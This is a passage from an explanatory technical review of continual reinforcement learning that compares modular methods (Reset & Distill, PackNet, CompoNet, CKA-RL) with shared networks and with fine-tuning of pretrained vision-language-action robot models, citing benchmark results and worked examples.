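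Their remedy, Reset & Distill, uses two policy networks. One learns the current task and the other stores all the skills:

1. The learner starts from random weights and trains on the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. The finished learner produces a set of example states with the action probabilities it would use in each.
3. The storage network trains to reproduce these probabilities, a process called distillation. It also trains on saved examples from earlier tasks, which protects the old skills.
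4. The agent saves a small sample of the new examples and resets the learner.

Ahn and colleagues tested the method on an easy sequence of tasks, where negative transfer was rare, and a hard one, where it was common. They define transfer as success at the end of training on a task minus the success of an agent trained from scratch. ClonEx, one of the methods they compared, also trains on saved action probabilities but doesn't reset its learner. The results for SAC were:

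| Method | Transfer, easy | Transfer, hard | Forgetting, easy | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | −0.096 | −0.500 | 0.900 | 0.504 |
| EWC | −0.071 | −0.457 | 0.852 | 0.512 |
| ClonEx | −0.057 | −0.513 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.002 | −0.041 | 0.000 | 0.008 |

ClonEx hardly forgot anything but learned the hard sequence poorly. Reset & Distill solved both forgetting and poor learning. Its transfer scores were near zero, as expected of a learner that starts each task from scratch and so can't benefit from earlier ones. The transfer score ignores learning speed, so it would miss much of that lost benefit. In a game like *Freeway*, where old policies help a new module find its first reward, resetting could be a serious disadvantage.

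The networks in Reset & Distill don't grow, but the collection of saved examples does.

### How quickly modular designs grow

In progressive networks, each new column takes input from every earlier one, and each connected pair needs its own lateral weights. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n tasks, which is 45 for 10 tasks and 4,950 for 100, so the total number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks.

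CompoNet's total number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of tasks, because the attention heads in each module apply the same weights to every earlier policy. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes a test with six actions, a state summary of 64 numbers and an internal size of 256. At these sizes, a module's two attention heads need 37,376 weights between them, whether there are three earlier modules or 300.

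In theory, CompoNet's running time still grows quadratically with the number of modules, because each module has to process the outputs of all earlier ones. The researchers measured the running time with up to 300 modules and did not see quadratic growth. One likely reason is that each output contains only six numbers, so comparing them adds little to the fixed time each module takes to run. The test measured speed and size, but the longest sequence CompoNet learned in the study had 20 tasks, and an agent that had learned 300 in sequence might run into other problems.

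PackNet avoids growth by dividing one network among tasks. After training on a task, it prunes the network by removing the weights that seem to matter least, usually those closest to zero. It then briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover lost performance and freezes them. The next task can use the frozen weights but train only those freed by pruning. A mask for each task records which weights to use.

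PackNet retains old skills at a fixed network size by giving up plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. If each task keeps half of the free weights, a network with a million weights has 62,500 free after four tasks and fewer than 1,000 after ten. Reserving 5% of the weights for each of 20 tasks would be fairer, but the agent would need to know the number of tasks in advance.

If every task requires some information of its own, a fixed memory will eventually fill up, whatever the agent's design. Suppose an agent has 100 megabytes of memory and each module takes up two. It can store 50 modules. If half of each module could be the same for all tasks, the agent would store that half once and have room for 99. Compression also helps, and Nath and colleagues found that AMSC's masks could be stored at lower precision with little loss. But these savings only delay the point at which the agent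 has to stop learning, grow or give up some of what it knows. It could avoid that point only if later tasks needed almost nothing new, or if it could safely forget tasks that will never return.

### Merging skills to save space

Consolidation combines several skills in the same storage, so that the agent can add new ones without growing. Schwarz, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, do this with two networks, an active column that learns the current task and a knowledge base that stores all earlier skills. In the progress phase, the knowledge base is frozen and the active column trains, with sideways connections that let it use old features. In the compress phase, the agent distills the active column into the knowledge base. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the loss for this second phase, which amounts to

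L = (difference between the two networks' outputs) + ½ Σ γF (w − w*)²

The second term is the EWC penalty from the first section, applied to the knowledge base, with an added factor γ that sets how strongly the old importance scores count. This version keeps one running set of scores, so storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. *Continual Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Data Efficient Wireless Network Optimisation* (2024) applies the same two phases to controlling wireless networks.

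Merging brings back the basic cause of forgetting, because every compress phase changes weights that old skills depend on. The EWC penalty discourages harmful changes but can't rule them out. When γ is below 1, protection for the oldest tasks also fades. With γ = 0.9, a score shrinks to about 35% of its original value after ten more tasks.

Ahn and colleagues tested Progress & Compress with SAC and found forgetting of 0.871 on their easy sequence and 0.472 on the hard one, only slightly less than the 0.900 and 0.504 they found with sequential fine-tuning. With PPO, training broke down completely. They used Progress & Compress only as a baseline for their own method and may have tuned it less carefully, but in these tests replaying saved examples protected old skills far better than the EWC penalty did.

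They also used Progress & Compress to find out what causes negative transfer. In the sequence of sweeping, pushing and closing a window, they tried the active column with and without a reset between tasks, and with and without the connections to the knowledge base. The agent learned the pushing task only when they both reset the column and removed the connections, so even a module with fresh weights can fail because of what it receives from old ones. This result comes from a single sequence, but progressive networks use similar connections and may have the same problem.

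Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, merge skills in a different way. Their agent, CKA-RL, keeps the weights it learned on the first task as a fixed base. For every later task it learns a knowledge vector, which is a list of changes to those weights. The weights for task k are

θ_k = θ_base + Σ α_j v_j + v_k

where v_k is the new vector, the v_j are vectors from earlier tasks and the α_j are mixing weights that add up to 1. The new vector starts at zero, and the agent trains it together with the mixing weights while the base and the old vectors stay frozen. The pool also includes a vector of zeros. By giving that vector all the weight, the agent can ignore what it learned in earlier tasks apart from the base.

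Each vector has as many entries as the network has weights, so keeping them all would take as much memory as saving copies of the network. CKA-RL therefore limits the number of vectors. When the pool exceeds the limit, the agent merges the two vectors with the highest cosine similarity by averaging them. Hu and colleagues report that CKA-RL improved on the best earlier methods by 4.20% in overall performance and 8.02% in forward transfer across three benchmarks.

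Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, so averaging can damage both skills even when the similarity is 1. Suppose the two-weight network from the first section has base weights (1, 1). One task has the input (1, 0) and target −1, which requires the change (−2, 0). Another has the same input and target −5, which requires (−6, 0). The two changes have a cosine similarity of 1, and their average is (−4, 0). Adding that average to the base gives an output of −3, which is wrong by 2 for both tasks.

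Repeated merging also dilutes older skills. If the agent averages vectors A and B and later averages the result with C, the new vector is a quarter A, a quarter B and half C. SANE also lost a skill by merging modules.

Whether this makes CKA-RL forget depends on what else it stores. The published algorithm returns a complete set of weights for every task, and an agent that keeps them all can still perform each old task exactly as before. But its storage then grows by one full network per task, and the limit on the pool restricts only the knowledge available for learning new tasks. To avoid storing those networks, the agent would have to rebuild their weights from the merged vectors, and any error introduced by averaging would cause forgetting.

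## Do separate modules beat one shared network?

Separate modules need extra storage, so they are justified only if a shared network does clearly worse. Small shared networks did much worse until researchers found better ways to rehearse old tasks. Large pretrained robot models can now match separate modules without rehearsal, though only under certain conditions.

### Small networks trained from scratch

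When Wołczyk and colleagues introduced Continual World in 2021, they tested seven methods on CW20, the sequence that repeats ten robot-arm tasks. Every agent had the task label and a separate output layer for each task, so the methods differed mainly in how they treated the four shared layers of 256 units. These are averages over 20 runs, with joint training for comparison:

| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
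|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| Replay of all old experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Joint training | 0.65 | – | – |

PackNet did best, beating even joint training, which struggles when some tasks have much larger rewards than others. The two methods that penalize weight changes preserved old skills but slowed new learning. PackNet avoided that problem with about 50% more weights and 15% more training time than fine-tuning, but it used its capacity inefficiently. When the ten tasks were repeated, PackNet learned them no faster than the first time, with forward transfer of 0.17 compared with 0.21.

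The failure of replay is odd because the agent stored every step it took. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, linked the problem to the critic. Their SAC agent has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. Ordinary replay trains both networks on old tasks. Behavioral cloning trains only the actor on them, using a saved sample of old states and outputs, as Reset & Distill does. The critic can then forget old tasks without direct harm because the agent uses it only for training. Cloning scored 0.83 on CW20, while ordinary replay scored 0.09. Even a weak penalty on changes to the critic's outputs lowered cloning's score on CW10 from 0.82 to 0.77.

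The full method, ClonEx, which Ahn and colleagues later compared with Reset & Distill, also improves the start of each task. It tries every old output layer, then uses the one that earns the most reward for the first 10,000 steps instead of acting randomly. On CW20, ClonEx reached 0.87 with forward transfer of 0.54, while PackNet with the same kind of start reached 0.82 and 0.23. ClonEx, which uses a mostly shared network, therefore did better even in this fairer comparison, though it needed data from old tasks.

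In the same study, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks and varied what they carried over from the first task to the second. Starting the second task with the first task's critic gave an average forward transfer of 0.20. Freezing all of that critic except its output layer lowered the average to −1.29, and transfer was negative in every pair. Features that a critic learns from a single task are evidently a poor basis for learning the next one, which is a concern for modular designs.

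In *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Caccia, Mueller and colleagues also removed the task labels and the separate output layers. Their agent, 3RL, combines replay with a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of recent states, actions and rewards. The agent can use this summary to infer its current task during an episode. Replay makes up at most 80% of each training batch. Without this limit, old tasks would make up 90% of the batch by the tenth task.

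3RL did better than every other continual agent in the study, including agents with task labels and separate output layers. On a sequence of 20 robot-arm tasks, it matched the same kind of network trained on all the tasks at once. Its gradients conflicted less from one training example to another, and across the agents, less conflict correlated with higher success (a correlation of −0.75 between conflict and success).

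But 3RL leaves open whether sharing is better. It did not compare against PackNet, and its continual agents learned only four of the ten tasks on CW10. A separate network for each task still performed best on individual tasks. The experiment does show that a shared network with memory can sometimes work without a task label. Raw replay worked for 3RL even though it had failed in Continual World, and a random sample of old experience also did well in the later comparison with AMSC. The difference from Continual World may come from the recurrent memory, the limit on replay or the corrected reward functions.

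### Fine-tuning a large pretrained model

Before the first task of a sequence, a vision-language-action model has already learned from large collections of images, text and robot recordings. It can often do part of a new task before any further training. These models have billions of weights, so researchers often adapt them with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

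W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is called the rank and is usually small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but with r = 32, B and A together have only about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. After training, the agent can add the correction BA to W₀, so the network does not have to grow.

A low rank limits what the correction can change. Suppose r = 1 and A = (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), A gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the layer's output stays the same whatever B is. The correction affects only inputs whose two numbers differ.

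In March 2026, *Simple Recipe Works* compared eight ways of training models on tasks from LIBERO. The main model had 7 billion weights. It received a camera image and a written instruction, and it earned a reward only if it completed the task. In training, the model makes a group of attempts, and the algorithm scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attempts succeed, the successes score +1 and the failures −1. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. This is on-policy learning, because the model learns from its own recent attempts rather than from stored experience or demonstrations.

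The table shows the success rate on the training tasks at the end of the sequence (in percent), then the change in success rate on tasks outside the sequence (in percentage points).

| Method | Spatial | Object | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 / +5.6 | 93.2 / +5.8 | 89.8 / +3.3 |
| Separate weights per task | 79.6 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 0.0 | 88.4 / 0.0 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 / −2.3 | 88.8 / +7.1 | 88.8 / −0.1 |
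| EWC | 66.1 / +1.1 | 82.6 / +5.6 | 86.6 / +3.1 |
| Joint training | 85.8 / −0.3 | 95.7 / +8.0 | 90.5 / +1.8 |

Sequential fine-tuning, which had scored 0.05 in Continual World, caused little forgetting, with 0.3 points on the spatial tasks and 1.0 on the object tasks. On the long-horizon tasks, forgetting was −2.4, meaning that old skills improved. Joint training did better on the training tasks, but doubling the number of attempts on the weakest task could close the largest gaps.

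Agents with separate weights for each task showed no forgetting and no transfer between tasks. They scored only 0.8 to 1.6 points below fine-tuning on the training tasks, which is little more than noise with three runs per method. Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage on unseen tasks, where an agent with separate weights can only use the original model.

This comparison does not rule out better modular designs. Unlike CompoNet's modules, the separate weights could not build on one another, and the agent did not start each task from a saved copy of the previous network. Storage is also a weaker objection to separate corrections than to separate whole networks. A rank-32 correction for this model has about 100 million weights, so 70 of them would take about as much space as another copy of the model.

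### Why fine-tuning forgot so little

The researchers repeated the spatial sequence and removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Final success | Forgetting | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Demonstrations instead of on-policy learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network with 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| No LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

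The small network's forgetting score looks mild only because the network learned so little. The network started with a success rate of about 67% and lost most of that skill.

On-policy learning probably helps because it changes behavior gradually. If a demonstration contains an action to which the model gives a probability of 0.001, the loss is −log(0.001), or about 6.9, and training pushes the model hard toward that action. In on-policy learning, the model almost never tries the action, so training mostly adjusts the probabilities of actions it already takes.

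To explain the effect of size, the researchers estimated how sharply the loss on the pretraining tasks curves along the new task's gradient. Lower curvature should mean less forgetting, according to the formula in the first section. The average was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one. But they scaled each network's numbers by its most important weight, so a few extreme weights in the large model could account for part of the difference.

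LoRA's benefit does not seem to depend on a low rank. Raising the rank from 32 to 512 increased forgetting only from 0.3 to 0.6 points, even though the weight changes at rank 512 were about as varied as those in full fine-tuning. The researchers point out that full fine-tuning changed some layers much more than others. Its changes were also about ten times larger overall than LoRA's, which may matter just as much.

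### How far the result reaches

Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the researchers changed the camera, the lighting, the robot's position and the order of the tasks, and when they used two other pretrained models in different simulators. Retention also remained high over a sequence of 30 tasks. However, all these tests had some features in common.

The written instruction serves as a task label, so the model never has to infer which skill to use. It also separates tasks that would otherwise conflict, like the extra input in the first section's two-weight example. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a robot would perform if it had to detect task changes from its rewards alone.

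The tasks within each sequence are also related. In LIBERO, one robot arm moves everyday objects, and its actions always have the same format. Positive transfer is more likely between two such tasks than between two unrelated video games.

Finally, the model starts with some skill, with initial success rates of about 57% on the spatial tasks, 56% on the object tasks and 83% on the long-horizon tasks. The lowest initial rate in any simulator was about 19%. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. To learn a task it cannot do at all, the model would need demonstrations or a more informative reward.

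### Learning from demonstrations

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, another March 2026 study, supports the same conclusion less than its title suggests, because its models learned from demonstrations and their resistance depended on replay. With replay of 20% of the old data, two pretrained models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, had average forgetting of −0.016 and 0.027 on a scale where 1 is a complete loss, compared with 0.127 to 0.245 for small networks trained from scratch. Without replay, the pretrained models' forgetting was between 0.56 and 0.76 on two LIBERO suites, and EWC helped very little.

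Pretraining mattered most when the replay buffer was small. When the buffer held 20% of the old data, a version of Pi0 trained from scratch forgot no more than the pretrained version, but its average success was 0.66 instead of 0.86. At 2%, forgetting was roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for pretrained models and 0.4 to 0.5 for the small networks.

Some of the lost skill was also easy to recover. After learning another task, Pi0 needed only 6% to 11% of the original training steps to regain its best performance on the old one, while a small network needed 33% to 187%. Low performance on an old task therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost everything it learned, but a robot that has to retrain before doing an old job has still lost the skill for practical purposes.

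In May 2026, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* moved the question to physical robots. Its ten tasks included hanging up a cup, folding a towel and packing a bag, half of them with one arm and half with two. The researchers trained all 2.7 billion weights of a pretrained model on demonstrations and scored partial completion from 0 to 100:

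| Method | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy of the model per task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| Sequential fine-tuning with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Joint training | 82.6 | 83.2 |

Sequential fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 81.0 points on earlier one-arm tasks and 68.6 on earlier two-arm tasks. Replay removed the loss, and the shared model then outperformed separate copies by about ten points. By the last one-arm task, the shared model was replaying only 25 of the 500 demonstrations from each earlier task, and with a tenth of that storage it still showed no average forgetting. The experiments used a single random seed, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

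They argue that simulated studies, including the two from March, overestimate how well these models remember. Simulated tasks are too similar, pretraining may already have covered them, and both March studies scaled the robot's actions using statistics from the whole task sequence, which reveals information about future tasks.

These criticisms are reasonable, but the results conflict less than they appear to. The real-robot study used demonstrations without LoRA and, in its worst case, without replay. *Simple Recipe Works* also found severe forgetting (78.7 points) when it replaced on-policy learning with demonstrations, as did the other March study when it left out replay. In all three studies, pretrained models forgot badly when they simply imitated one set of demonstrations after another. None of the studies tested on-policy learning with LoRA on a sequence of real-robot tasks, so we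 don't know whether the most favorable simulated result would hold there.

Joint training was the best method on the training tasks in *Simple Recipe Works*, but on real robots it did clearly worse than replay, even with the same number of training steps. The real-robot study attributes this to conflicts between gradients, but in the one-arm sequence most of the gap comes from one task, pressing a button, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay scored 100.

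### Sharing some parts and separating others

An agent can also share what every task needs and separate the rest. In September 2026, *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* tested this with world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. All tasks shared a backbone that processed camera images and predicted what would happen next. Each task had its own heads for rewards, value estimates and the policy, and these heads were frozen when the task ended. The final, combined task might be to open a drawer and then put a cube inside.

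Separate heads did not prevent forgetting, because new tasks kept changing the backbone that fed them. Fine-tuning the backbone sequentially led to the most forgetting. Replaying 5% of the old experience roughly halved forgetting and gave the best forward transfer, while PackNet nearly eliminated forgetting but transferred less.

The researchers then made the prediction part modular too. The agent added three experts for each task, froze the earlier ones and learned how to blend them. This did no better than a comparable shared model while the image encoder kept changing. Pretraining the encoder on demonstrations of every task and then freezing it kept the modules' inputs stable, and forgetting fell to 3.9 points, compared with 35.0 for the shared model with the same encoder. Forward transfer was similar, at 36.2 for the modular model and 38.1 for the shared one. However, a real agent could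 not pretrain its encoder on future tasks, and the modular model also had more capacity.

In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) froze all the weights of a robot policy and trained a small module to steer it. The policy turns a camera image, an instruction and random numbers, called noise, into a short series of actions, and the same inputs always produce the same actions. The steering module learns to choose noise that leads to better actions.

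All tasks share the steering module, so it can forget. The agent protects it by rehearsing old tasks in imagination:

1. For each old task, the agent stores a few starting images.
2. A frozen world model imagines how the task would continue from those images if the previous steering module were in control.
3. While the new module learns the current task, a penalty keeps its outputs on the imagined states close to those of the previous module.

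Each module outputs an average and a standard deviation for each noise value. If both modules use a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for one value is half the squared difference between their averages. Averages of 0.5 and 1.5 give a penalty of 0.5.

Tharwat and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks in each of two simulators. Each cell gives average success at the end, then forgetting in points.

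| Method | CALVIN | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.7 / – | 10.4 / – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 11.7 / 53.2 | 1.0 / 61.4 |
| Steering without rehearsal | 63.6 / 1.6 | 16.9 / 78.3 |
| Steering with stored attempts | 74.0 / 5.8 | 73.9 / 11.6 |
| Steering with imagined rehearsal | 74.8 / 5.7 | 74.9 / 8.3 |
| Separate steering module per task | 81.8 / 0.0 | 91.3 / 0.0 |
| One steering module trained jointly | 67.3 / – | 54.6 / – |

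Imagined rehearsal worked as well as stored attempts and needed far less storage, about 400 images instead of 59,000 on LIBERO. Rehearsal didn't require a very accurate world model. Policies that learned the LIBERO tasks from the same model's imagined demonstrations succeeded only 19.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for policies that learned from real ones. On a real robot arm, imagined rehearsal preserved an average gain of 30 points across three tasks, while steering without rehearsal preserved about half of that.

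Separate modules outperformed a shared one by 7 points on CALVIN and 16 on LIBERO. They received the task's identity, but each task already comes with an instruction that could identify it. They are also tiny compared with the policy, so storing eight of them takes little memory. A shared module would be better if the agent had to handle unfamiliar instructions or a very large number of tasks.

The severe forgetting with LoRA does not necessarily contradict *Simple Recipe Works*, because neither test combined LoRA with both a large pretrained model and on-policy learning, as that paper did. The CALVIN agent used on-policy learning, but its policy had learned from only 150 demonstrations per task. The LIBERO agent used a large pretrained model but learned off-policy, from stored experience. Both policies also generate actions from noise, and *Simple Recipe Works* notes that such models need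 tighter limits on how much they change.

### When separation still pays

The case for separation is strongest when the agent has neither a large pretrained model nor access to old data. Under these conditions, PackNet scored 0.80 in Continual World, compared with 0.60 for EWC and 0.05 for fine-tuning. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the agent can keep some old data, as ClonEx and the real-robot experiments with replay showed, but privacy rules or limited storage can make keeping old data impossible. A large pretrained model that learns on-policy with LoRA may need no old data, but the evidence for this comes from simulated tasks that the model could already partly do.

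Conflicting tasks are another reason to use separate modules, especially when the input doesn't show which one applies. For example, "put the cup away" might mean the left shelf for one person and the right shelf for another. The experiments with pretrained models did not include such cases, but milder conflicts appeared on the real robots. Training on one-arm tasks damaged two-arm skills until the researchers increased replay and drew twice as many examples from the two-arm tasks.

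Some skills also have to survive without any loss, such as an emergency stop that engineers have tested and approved. Even when average forgetting is only 0.3 points, a single skill can lose much more. In a sequence of ten tasks, one skill could lose 18 points while the other nine gained about 2 each, and the average would still be close to zero. Freezing the weights for a critical skill prevents such a loss, provided that the inputs to those weights don't change and the agent loads the weights when it needs the skill.
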